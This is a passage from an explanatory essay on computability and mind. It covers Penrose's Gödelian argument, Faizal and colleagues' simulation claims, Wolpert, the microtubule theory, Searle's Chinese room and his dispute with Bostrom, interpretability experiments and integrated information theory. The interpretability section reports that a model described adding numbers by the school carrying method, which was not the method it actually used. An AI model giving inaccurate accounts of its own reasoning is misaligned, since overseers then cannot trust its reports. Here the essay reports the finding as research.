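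Chalmers thinks the mistake is in the premise "I know that I am sound", because certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even for a being that isn't a machine. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would also believe that I believed it, and my beliefs would contradict each other. So if I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I can conclude that I don't believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so I have proved S and now believe it. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but can't know it with the certainty Penrose's argument needs.

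Penrose (1996) replied that a mind can trust itself if it limits what that trust covers. He restricts his argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is equivalent to such a statement, because it is true exactly when a program searching for an exception would run for ever. The sentence S is about beliefs, so the restriction excludes it, and Chalmers's contradiction no longer arises.

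The logician Solomon Feferman had laid some of the groundwork for this reply. According to Penrose, Feferman pointed out in his review *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that the book used "sound" in two senses, sometimes for a system that is right about a restricted class of statements and sometimes for one that is right more generally. Feferman also found technical errors. Penrose acknowledged them but said they did not affect his main argument.

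Penrose's reply does avoid the contradiction. But his example of a mind that safely trusts itself is one he defines as always right about such statements, and he hasn't shown that human mathematicians are like that. A simpler difficulty is that a machine could be programmed to assume that whatever program it was running was sound. If it then went through Penrose's reasoning, it would wrongly conclude that it wasn't running the program it was actually running. So anyone who follows the reasoning can conclude either that people are not machines, as Penrose does, or that "whatever program I am, it is sound" is not a reliable step in a proof, however natural it seems.

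In 1951, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that people can never solve. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, agrees that the theorems alone don't refute the view that minds are machines. He also derives general results that imply Lucas's own arithmetic would be inconsistent.

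Some writers think people have already done what no computer can. Syropoulos (2018), in *Can we debug the Universe?*, cites Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. A machine that tried one set of numbers after another would never finish, yet Andrew Wiles proved the theorem. But a machine can search through proofs instead of numbers. If Wiles's proof can be written out in a formal system, as mathematicians expect, such a machine would eventually find it.

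A brute-force search would not find Wiles's proof in any useful time, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of just 1,000 symbols. Wiles needed a better method, but that method may still be computable.

### From minds to the universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply the same theorem to physics. They suppose that the theory of quantum gravity will take the form of a formal system:

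F_QG = {L_QG, Σ_QG, R_alg}

L_QG is a language with symbols for things such as quantum states, fields and curvature. Σ_QG is a list of axioms, and R_alg is the set of rules for calculating with them. Space and time are not among the axioms, because the theory is supposed to produce them. The system they form must have a finite list of axioms (or one that a computer can generate), include arithmetic, be consistent, and account for all physical phenomena.

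The first three requirements are enough for Gödel's theorem to apply, so some true statements can't be proved in the system. Faizal and colleagues say that these correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They don't derive this. Gödel's construction produces a sentence about numbers, and they would have to show that a black hole's state depends on such a sentence.

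They add two other theorems. Alfred Tarski proved that a system of this kind can't define, in its own language, which of its sentences are true. Gregory Chaitin measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He proved that each system has a complexity limit and can't prove that any particular string exceeds it. Faizal and colleagues misstate this as the claim that every sentence above the limit is undecidable. If n is a number with a billion random digits, the sentence "n = n" is extremely complex by Chaitin's measure, yet any system of arithmetic proves it in a line or two.

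To make up for the unprovable truths, they add a "truth predicate" T, a label that marks statements as true. The larger theory is:

M_ToE = {L_QG ∪ {T}, Σ_QG ∪ Σ_T, R_alg ∪ R_nonalg}

Here Σ_T is a list of axioms about T that no computer can generate, and R_nonalg is a rule of inference that no computer can apply. Together they supply what Faizal and colleagues call "non-algorithmic understanding". The paper cites Lucas and Penrose as showing that this understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof.

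They place four conditions on T. Whatever T marks as true must hold in every model of the original theory, meaning every structure that satisfies its axioms. T must cover everything the original theory can prove, and it must respect logical consequence. Finally, no computer can list all the statements that T marks as true.

The first condition defeats the purpose of T. Their language is "first-order", the standard kind in logic, and Gödel had proved earlier that in such a language any statement that holds in every model of a theory can be proved from that theory. So T could mark as true only statements that ordinary calculation already reaches, and Gödel's sentence is not one of them. They could repair this by requiring only that the statements hold for the ordinary whole numbers.

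Even after that repair, the conclusion about simulations depends on whether T describes anything in nature. Faizal and colleagues argue that a simulation is a program and would leave out everything T adds, so our universe is "definitely not a simulation". But mathematicians can define any number of non-computable objects, and defining one doesn't make it part of the physical world. Faizal and colleagues compare T to the geometry of curved space, which general relativity uses to describe gravity. Astronomers have measured an effect of that curvature, the bending of starlight around the Sun, but nobody has measured an effect of T.

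### Running a program without answering every question about it

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that Faizal and colleagues confuse what a system can prove with what a computer can run. He illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

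Suppose three live cells form a horizontal row. The two at the ends have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and on the next step it turns back into a row.

Other patterns are much harder to predict. One with only five live cells changes for 1,103 steps before it settles. People can build working computers out of live cells, so no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle. But a cheap laptop can run any finite pattern without knowing whether it will settle, because each step only requires counting each cell's live neighbours.

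A universe would be impossible to simulate in this way only if its next state depended on the answer to such an unanswerable question. For example, a particle that met a coded description of a Game of Life pattern might always turn left within a second if the pattern would eventually settle, and right if it wouldn't. No program could reproduce that particle's behaviour for every pattern. Physicists call processes that compute what no Turing machine can "hypercomputation", and Redden points out that there is no evidence of any in nature.

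Faizal and colleagues count undecidable problems in physics as that evidence. The best known of these problems concerns the spectral gap, which is the difference between a material's lowest energy and its next lowest. In a block of ten particles with two states each, a computer can find the gap from a table with 1,024 rows and columns. For larger blocks the table soon becomes too big to handle in practice, though a computer with enough time and memory could still find the gap to any desired accuracy. But Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that it is undecidable whether a gap remains as the block grows without limit.

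The results that Faizal and colleagues cite on phase diagrams and on whether a material settles into thermal equilibrium also concern systems of unlimited size, and the equilibrium result assumes unlimited time as well. A result about supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between types of particle, shows instead that no single program can answer a certain question for every theory in an infinite family. None of these theorems describes a finite object whose measured behaviour a computer couldn't reproduce. They do show that a researcher may be unable to predict how a very large sample behaves from small ones, which seriously limits science but doesn't prevent a computer from simulating the sample.

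Other replies are more mixed. Popular Science's *Why we (probably) aren’t living in a computer simulation* quotes Melvin Vopson and Javier Moreno, who object that a simulator in another kind of universe need not obey our physics. This objection works only if the simulator's computer can do what no Turing machine can, because Gödel's theorem is mathematics and applies to ordinary programs in any universe. The forum essay *Computation Without a Simulator* agrees with Faizal and colleagues that the universe can't be a simulation, but denies that it is non-computational. These two positions are hard to defend together, since a large enough computer could run any universe that is an ordinary computation.

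*Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* makes the same objection to refutations of this kind and to Vazza's: Bostrom never required a complete physical simulation. His simulators could leave out a black hole's non-computable properties, and would have a problem only if human brains used the non-computable process. Faizal and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends heavily on their appeal to Lucas and Penrose.

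### Wolpert's universe that simulates itself

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute starts from the opposite assumption, that physics is computable, in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert 2024; published in a journal in December 2025). In his version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, a program can calculate a universe's future state from its present one. He adds a "reverse" thesis, that the universe contains a computer able to run any program. If one universe satisfies the reverse thesis and another satisfies the original thesis, the first can simulate the second.

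He then asks whether a universe that satisfies both could simulate itself. This seems impossible, because the simulated universe would contain the computer, which would be running a simulation that contained the computer, and so on without end. But the logician Stephen Kleene had shown in the 1930s how a program can make use of its own complete text. A sentence in English can do something similar:

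Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the whole sentence, although the sentence doesn't contain a full copy of itself. With Kleene's theorem, Wolpert proves that for any length of time Δt there is a program n such that, for every starting state w of the world outside the computer:

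output of n, given w = state of the whole universe after Δt, if it starts from w with n in the computer

The whole universe includes the computer, so the program correctly calculates its own state part of the way through its own run.

A computer calculating the future of a world that includes itself usually can't finish in time for the result to be useful as a forecast. If a laptop takes a week to calculate the state of the world one day after the calculation starts, the result will include the laptop as it was after that first day, with six days of work left. There is no contradiction, because the calculation never requires the answer before it is finished.

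Neukart and colleagues (2022) listed as one of their constraints that the universe cannot be simulated at full scale from within. Wolpert's result conflicts with this less than it appears to. His computer can always add more memory, the rest of his universe has a finite number of states, and his "universe" may be a simplified description of part of a real one. He doesn't ask whether anyone could build the computer, and Vazza's energy limits suggest that nobody in our universe could.

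Wolpert also proves that many questions about simulations are undecidable. This directly supports Redden, because Wolpert assumes his universes are computable, so a computer can run them even though no program can answer every question about them.

Some of Wolpert's other conclusions are philosophical. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), simulations inside simulations need not become weaker at each level, and there could be several versions of one person, all equally that person. The mathematics shows only that the versions go through the same states. Whether each has experiences depends on substrate independence, which he doesn't try to prove.

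Faizal and colleagues assume that nature contains truths no program can generate. Wolpert assumes the opposite for his theorems, but says he isn't claiming that it holds in our universe. He observes that nobody has ever proposed an experiment on a fully specified, closed system whose result would be impossible in theory to calculate beforehand. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that modern physics doesn't support the physical Church-Turing thesis because our models of nature are so incomplete. But that incompleteness isn't evidence that nature contains non-computable processes.

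### Quantum collapse in microtubules

Penrose accepts that the brain is physical, so he needs a physical process that no computer can reproduce. He proposes new physics because he doesn't find such a process in established physics. The equation that governs quantum systems between measurements is computable, and random measurement results wouldn't give anyone mathematical insight.

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. When somebody measures it, only one of them is found. Penrose suggests that superpositions also collapse by themselves, because of gravity, after a time of roughly:

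τ = ħ ÷ E

ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass in the superposition and with the distance between its two positions. A single electron would remain in superposition for an enormously long time, while a cat would collapse almost at once. Penrose conjectures that the choice between the two states is not random but non-computable. He has no equation for that choice.

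Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, thin protein tubes that give cells their shape and carry materials along nerve fibres. Hameroff and Penrose propose that the proteins in many microtubules enter a shared superposition, and that each collapse is a moment of experience. They often use an interval of about 25 milliseconds, which matches a common rhythm of brain activity.

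Chalmers sees no reason why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience any more than computations do. He says the theory might help to explain behaviour if behaviour turned out to be non-computable, but experience would remain as puzzling as before.

A superposition in warm, wet tissue also has to last long enough. Collisions with water molecules and charged atoms quickly destroy its observable effects, a process physicists call decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is 250 billion times too short for an interval of 25 milliseconds. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed a much larger separation between the two states than their theory does, and they revised the figure to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. This is still 250 to 2,500 times too short, but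 they suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might make up the difference.

### Testing the microtubule theory

The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland argued in 1995 that gout patients take colchicine, a drug that breaks up microtubules, without losing consciousness. Penrose and Hameroff replied that their critics had some important facts wrong, and Hameroff said that little colchicine gets into the brain.

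In 2024 a team led by Michael Wiest at Wellesley College tested epothilone B, a drug that does reach the brain and has the opposite effect, making microtubules more stable. The team injected male rats with either 0.75 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight or the same fluid without the drug, then had them breathe 4% isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. With the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose their righting reflex, which turns them over when they are placed on their backs. This is a large effect, about 1.9 times the typical variation in the measurements.

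This suggests that isoflurane works partly by acting on microtubules. Wiest thinks it also supports the quantum theory, because he knows of no ordinary mechanism by which an anaesthetic could cause unconsciousness by binding to microtubules. That inference is much weaker. Microtubules carry supplies to synapses, so a drug that stabilises them could alter how nerve cells signal without any superposition. The experiment was also small, used only males and measured a reflex instead of experience. Even if the explanation were quantum, the process might still be computable, as standard quantum processes are.

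Other tests have given mixed results. In 2024 a separate team reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that survives at room temperature. The effect is very brief, though, and nobody has shown that nerve cells use it. Physicists under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for the faint radiation that the simplest theory of gravity-related collapse predicts, and didn't find it. They concluded in 2022 that a microtubule theory based on that theory of collapse was highly implausible. Versions that predict no such radiation remain possible.

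### What evidence of a non-computable process would look like

Finding a physical process that does something no computer can do would be decisive. Showing this would be difficult, because any finite set of results could have come from a program with the right answers stored. Suppose a device could tell whether any given program would eventually stop. Correct answers to a million questions that existed before the device was built would prove little. But if researchers chose new programs after sealing the device, and mathematicians later confirmed thousands of its answers with long, difficult proofs, stored answers would be a very poor explanation. A well-tested theory of quantum collapse that predicted the device's success would make the case much stronger.

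People don't perform like such a device. In 2024 an online group proved that a Turing machine with five internal states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. The proof took years of collective work and a lot of help from computers. The group has also found a six-state machine for which the question of whether it stops depends on a problem resembling the Collatz conjecture, unsolved since the 1930s. Neither this work nor the AI-made proofs of 2026 give any sign that people have an ability programs lack. That doesn't refute Penrose, who claims only that human understanding isn't bound by any fixed program.

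If Penrose is right, ordinary computers might never match the best mathematicians at finding new axioms, because formal search helps least there. This would block superintelligence only if the weakness extended well beyond mathematics. The obstacle to simulating people would be more direct, because no standard computer could run an exact copy of a brain that depended on a non-computable process.

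## Searle's Chinese room: simulating understanding and having it

Penrose thinks no program could do everything a mathematician does. The philosopher John Searle was willing to suppose that a program could hold a conversation as well as any person, but he denied that running it would be enough for understanding. He meant the third sense of the word, grasping a meaning as a conscious subject does. He thought computers lack some physical property of brains that better software can't supply.

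### The man in the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used the example of a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people will say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" claimed that a program like this literally understands the story.

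Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to those he receives. One batch is a story and another is a list of questions about it, but nobody has told him this. He follows the rules so well that people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't know that the story mentions a hamburger.

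People also hand him stories and questions in English. To those outside the room, his answers in the two languages seem equally good, but he understands only the English ones. A computer running the Chinese program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

In 1984 he gave the argument a more formal shape, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

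1. Programs are purely formal: they consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents: their thoughts mean something (semantics).
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

The room supports the third step. Searle concluded that no machine could understand purely because it runs the right program, which is a narrower claim than people often assume. He thought that brains are machines that think, and he allowed that engineers might build another kind of thinking machine, perhaps with different chemistry.

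Chalmers answers with a parody. Recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse a recipe with what happens when somebody follows it. Similarly, a program does nothing until it runs on a computer, which is a physical system whose parts cause each other to change state. Searle replies that these physical details are irrelevant to the program, since the same program could run on water pipes, and water pipes understand nothing. He may be right that the pipes understand nothing, but the formal argument doesn't establish it, so his case depends on how convincing we find his examples.

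### Why a faster room makes no difference

With quicker hands and more paper, the man could answer sooner and handle longer stories, but he still wouldn't know what a single symbol meant. If Searle is right, no amount of computing power can make up for this, and if he is wrong, the program understands even when it runs slowly.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token. If the man in Searle's room did these by hand at one operation per second, each token would take him about 11,000 years.

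Some critics think this slowness misleads us. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine someone waving a magnet in a dark room. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark because they oscillate far too slowly for us to see. Someone who concluded that light can't be electromagnetic would be wrong, and perhaps Searle is making the same mistake about understanding.

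The example is a good warning against trusting intuition, but physicists can explain which frequencies are visible and why, while nobody has a theory of how fast a calculation must run before its symbols mean something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because an animal that works out the right response too late gets eaten. That is true of competent performance, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

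### The systems reply

The best-known objection is that the man, the rule book and the notes together understand Chinese, even though the man alone doesn't. He is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland disputes that. Some part of your mind solves the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if you can't solve them yourself.

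Another philosopher, David Cole, asks us to imagine a fuller conversation. If someone outside asks in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what they had for breakfast, the answers will describe someone other than Searle, perhaps a short woman from Chengdu who had noodles. Searle's memories and opinions don't affect what she says about herself. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to her, and we can't tell whether she has any by asking Searle.

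Searle complains that defenders of the systems reply simply insist that the system understands. This would be a fair complaint if they claimed to have proved it. But he set out to prove that there is no understanding in the room, so he has to rule out a second mind, and memorising the rules doesn't do that. The systems reply succeeds against his proof, though it gives no reason to think that the woman from Chengdu understands anything.

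People who predict simulated worlds expect a simulated medieval farmer to have beliefs of his own, separate from any the computer might have. If whatever runs the program lacks those beliefs, that is no evidence that the farmer lacks them too.

### The robot reply

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen and eaten one. Some critics therefore agree that the program in the room understands nothing, but think it could understand if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms.

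Searle replies that anyone who argues this has already conceded that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and the symbols are still only squiggles to him.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program was not enough, but thought Searle's answer to the robot reply was poor. A man shuffling papers inside the robot's head may connect symbols to hamburgers in the wrong way, but other kinds of connection might work. On several theories of meaning, an internal state is about hamburgers if hamburgers cause it in the right way. Fred Dretske, who held a theory of this kind, agreed with Searle about ordinary machines, because whatever meaning their states have comes from people. He thought states get genuine content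 from natural selection or learning, so a machine that learns may be able to have it.

This exchange remains open because philosophers haven't settled which theory of meaning is correct. If the robot reply is right, engineers can supply what is missing. People in a simulated world might have it too, since simulated hamburgers would cause their thoughts about hamburgers. Their word "hamburger" would then refer to something in the simulation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly that a brain in a vat couldn't use our words to mean what we mean by them.

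### The brain-simulator reply

Bostrom's argument depends most on the third reply. Suppose the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads the story, instead of using rules about restaurants. According to this reply, if she understands the story, the simulation should too.

Searle imagines the man in the room operating a vast network of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that simulating the brain's firing patterns leaves out its power to produce understanding.

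This argument differs from the original. In the room, Searle could report that he didn't understand. Nobody can report what it is like to be the pipes, so he relies on our feeling that plumbing doesn't think. That feeling is weak evidence, because a single nerve cell doesn't seem like the kind of thing that could understand Chinese either. If we had never met a thinking person, we would probably doubt that three pounds of wet cells exchanging chemicals could think.

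Copeland points out a further mistake. Searle rightly says that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates. But he then argues that a network of neurons doesn't understand Chinese because the man simulating it doesn't, which assumes that the two are alike in this respect.

These objections don't rule out Searle's positive claim, that understanding might depend on the chemistry of brains, as photosynthesis in plants depends on chlorophyll. He says it is an empirical question which other materials could produce understanding. But he doesn't say which features of the brain matter, so neuroscientists can't yet check whether a simulation has them. Other philosophers have approached the question by imagining surgeons replacing a brain's neurons with chips, one at a time, which leads to the theories of experience in the next section.

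### Could a wall run a word processor?

In the 1990s Searle added a more radical objection, that nothing is a computer in itself. People decide to treat one voltage as 0 and another as 1, and with enough ingenuity they could treat the molecules in a wall as running WordStar, an early word processor. If computation exists only relative to an observer, it can't explain why a brain has a mind, since a brain has one whether or not anyone is interpreting it. Searle used the idea again in 2014 against Bostrom, as New Savanna (2017) recounts.

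The philosopher Ned Block and others reply that to run a program, a computer must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives. If you enter 3 + 4 on a calculator, it displays 7. If you had entered 5 + 4 instead, it would have displayed 9. You could match the movements of a wall's molecules to a record of the first calculation, but you couldn't learn from the match what the wall would have done for 5 + 4. So whether something runs a particular program depends partly on causes and effects. This answers the point about walls, but it doesn't show that those causes and effects are enough for a mind.

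### A storm and a sum

Searle thought his critics were confusing simulation with duplication. No one expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or simulated lactation to produce milk. He asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

Arithmetic seems to be a counterexample. If a computer simulates an old brass calculating machine adding 17 and 25, the simulated wheels stop at 42, which is the real answer and can be used in a shop. Chalmers explains the difference by asking whether a property depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. You can replace the brass wheels with transistors and still get 42 if the transistors affect one another in the same pattern, but nothing is wet once you replace water with numbers in a computer's memory.

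Searle would not accept the example as it stands. He says a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4. On this view, a computer's apparent calculation is only "as-if calculation", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Dretske likewise held that adding machines don't literally add, and that people add by using them.

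Everyone agrees that the shopkeeper gets the right total, but Searle denies that the machine did what a child does when she adds up her pocket money and knows what the numbers stand for. Arithmetic therefore shows that simulation preserves competent performance. If a simulated engineer found the fault in a simulated bridge, builders could use a printout of her report to repair a real one. A new explanation found in a simulation could also be used outside it.

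If understanding depends only on the pattern of causes in a brain, it is like addition, which a computer really performs when it simulates it. If it also depends on the brain's material, it is like a storm, which a computer can simulate without producing any rain. Neither comparison settles the matter, because we would already have to know which one understanding resembles before we could use either as evidence.

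A simulated storm does wet simulated people, in the sense that the program records their clothes as wet and they run for shelter. The two sides disagree about whether any of them feels cold. If Searle is right, none of them does, and their complaints about the weather mean no more to them than the Chinese symbols do to him. The term for experience missing from Bostrom's formula, E, would then be zero, so we couldn't be simulated people.

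### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published Searle's review of two books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In that book, Bostrom warned that a machine far more capable than people might pursue aims disastrous for us. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the review at length and replies to it.

Searle argues that worrying about a machine with malicious motives makes sense only if the motives are real, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers have none. He says that these systems have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so he sees no real danger that they will rise up and kill us by themselves. He reasons the same way about Deep Blue, which in his view didn't literally play chess against Kasparov because it wasn't conscious that it was playing.

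Deep Blue still beat Kasparov. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush him. He would want to know which moves the machine tends to make and how good it is at making them, and learning that it didn't meet the definition of a chess player wouldn't help him.

Bostrom's worry doesn't require malice. He wrote that his definition of superintelligence was noncommittal about consciousness. In a footnote, he set aside whether a machine could have "true intentionality", the property of really being about something. He thought it could, but considered the question irrelevant to the book. MIRI notes that Searle mentions neither passage.

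The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains how a system could cause harm without any hostility. A system that maximises one quantity will often push everything else to an extreme. Suppose the owners of a chemical plant tell a system to maximise output, and its instructions don't mention the river that supplies the cooling water. If taking more water always adds slightly to output, the plan that maximises output uses the whole river. This is true whether or not the system wants anything in Searle's sense.

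Simpler software has already done damage without having beliefs or intending harm. In 2012 defective code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automatic trades in forty-five minutes and lost the company $440 million.

Searle accepts that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, which makes his position difficult to defend. Robots that can follow instructions to kill could also kill because somebody wrote their instructions badly. People would need protection from that danger even if, as Searle could reply, it came from people. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Searle argues from the difference between a person and a spell-checking program, which is weak evidence about what every possible computer could do.

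Searle's views could bear on superintelligence if consciousness turned out to be necessary for some kinds of performance, such as long-range planning or understanding other people. MIRI grants that nobody can rule this out. But that would be a different argument, and it would be hard for Searle to use, because he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. His Chinese room argument, if it works at all, applies even to a machine that performs perfectly, so it gives no reason to doubt predictions of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense or to expect a superintelligence to be safe.

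### What is in the rule book?

Searle says very little about how the rules work. The simplest rule book would list every possible question with an answer beside it. With 3,000 common characters, there are about 3.5 × 10⁶⁹ strings of twenty characters, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Most of these are nonsense, but a list of the sensible ones would still be far too long to use. One way to make the rule book compact enough is to represent restaurants, hamburgers and angry customers, and work out the answers from those representations.

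Researchers can test whether AI models contain representations of this kind. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict very accurately where each planet would be next. An astronomer could use Newton's law to make such predictions by calculating the force of gravity, which is proportional to the product of two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had found anything similar.

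They gave it a little further training to predict forces instead of positions, then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit its answers. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's. They contained meaningless combinations of sines and cosines, and they changed from one set of solar systems to another. Networks trained on the board game Othello hinted at the reason. They tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both, so they seemed to have learned little about the board beyond what they needed for the next move.

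The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about what AI can learn in general, because the network was small and had seen only orbits. Kepler also described the planets' paths accurately without knowing the law of gravity, and he understood something about them. The experiment measures competent performance on a new but related task. It is also relevant to the ability to create explanations, because Newton's law is an explanation.

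In 2025, Marina Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues looked for a different kind of gap in language models, between defining a concept and using it. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can usually also write a verse that follows it, so examiners often need to test only one of the two. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use each one. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time.

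The models did much worse at using the concepts they had just defined. They failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example, and 40% when they had to edit one. When they judged whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The researchers report this as a "Potemkin rate" of 0.55, on a scale where random guessing gives 1. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Beger and colleagues applied the same idea to the ARC puzzles and found similar results for newer models.

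These failures are also about how competently the models perform. They show that a good definition from a model is weaker evidence of its other abilities than the same definition from a student. The seven models are now well out of date, and newer ones may avoid some of these failures, although the ARC results suggest that the problem remains.

### Looking at the working

In both experiments, researchers inferred what a model had learned from its answers. Interpretability researchers examine the activity inside the network and change it to see what happens. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the same internal activity appeared in all three cases. Some of it corresponded to smallness and some to the idea of an opposite, while separate activity determined the language of the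 answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "small" with the activity for "hot", the model answered "cold" in the language of the question.

The result is convincing because replacing the shared activity changed the model's answers. If that activity had been a by-product, the answers would have stayed the same. So in Searle's terms, the model's rule book doesn't have a separate set of squiggles for Chinese. The Chinese and English words for "small" both produce the shared activity.

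The researchers also watched the model add 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated roughly how large the sum was, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one, which wasn't the method it had used.

In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model determines where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives each token as a code number, which does not directly show how many letters the token contains. The researchers found that the model had learned to keep a count of the characters in the current line, although its makers had never given it this information. The count is a position along a curve in the network's internal activity, and the model compares this position with the line's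 width to determine whether the next word will fit.

These results show what produces competent performance, and they count against the claim that language models only repeat surface patterns. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and claims that language models fatally undermine the Chinese room. But Searle said his argument applied to any program, so it doesn't depend on the rule book being shallow. If he had the rules of Claude 3.5 Haiku, he could follow them from the Chinese symbol for "small" to the numbers it shares with the English word, and on to the symbol for "large". He would see only numbers, and unless somebody told him, he wouldn't know that any of them had to do with size.

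A network that recovered Newton's law perfectly would not have changed Searle's mind either. These experiments test what a program's internal states do, and he denied that this could ever be enough for understanding. His critics can reply that if a state responds to small things, combines correctly with other ideas and guides the right answers, then it means "small", and nothing more is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this reply with an argument from evolution. A creature that behaved exactly as if it understood would escape predators and find mates just as well as one that did understand, so natural selection couldn't have favoured the one that understood.

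Evidence about brains could count for or against Searle more directly. Some studies of anaesthesia suggest that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between regions of the brain breaks down. If researchers found that consciousness always depended on that flow, and that the chemistry mattered only because it kept the information moving, Searle's view would become less plausible. It would gain support if they found a chemical process whose loss removed experience while the flow of information continued unchanged. However, such a study would probably have to rely on people's reports of their experiences, which also depend on the flow of information.

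## Integrated information theory and the claim that experience depends on the physical machine

Searle thought that computers lack some physical property of brains, but he didn't identify it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed one in 2004 with integrated information theory, which includes a formula for measuring the property. In his view, experience depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, so two machines can do exactly the same things while only one of them has experiences.

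### A system that affects itself as a whole

Most scientists who study consciousness look for brain activity that goes with experience. Tononi starts from experience and asks what a physical thing must be like to account for it. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) list five properties that they think every experience has. An experience exists for whoever has it, it is this particular experience, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure, as in the experience of a hand resting on a book. They then look for physical systems with matching properties.

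The most important requirement for computers is that the system is a single whole. In an example from Tononi and Koch (2015), someone who sees the word HONEYMOON on a blank page has one experience of the whole word, rather than separate experiences of HONEY and MOON. They conclude that the physical basis of an experience can't divide into independent pieces either, so each part must both influence the rest of the system and respond to it.

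Phi measures how far a system meets this requirement. To calculate it, you work out how much you can infer from the system's present state about its previous and next states. Then you imagine making the cut between its parts that makes the least difference, and work out how much of that information is lost. If none is lost, the supposed system is two separate things and its phi is zero.

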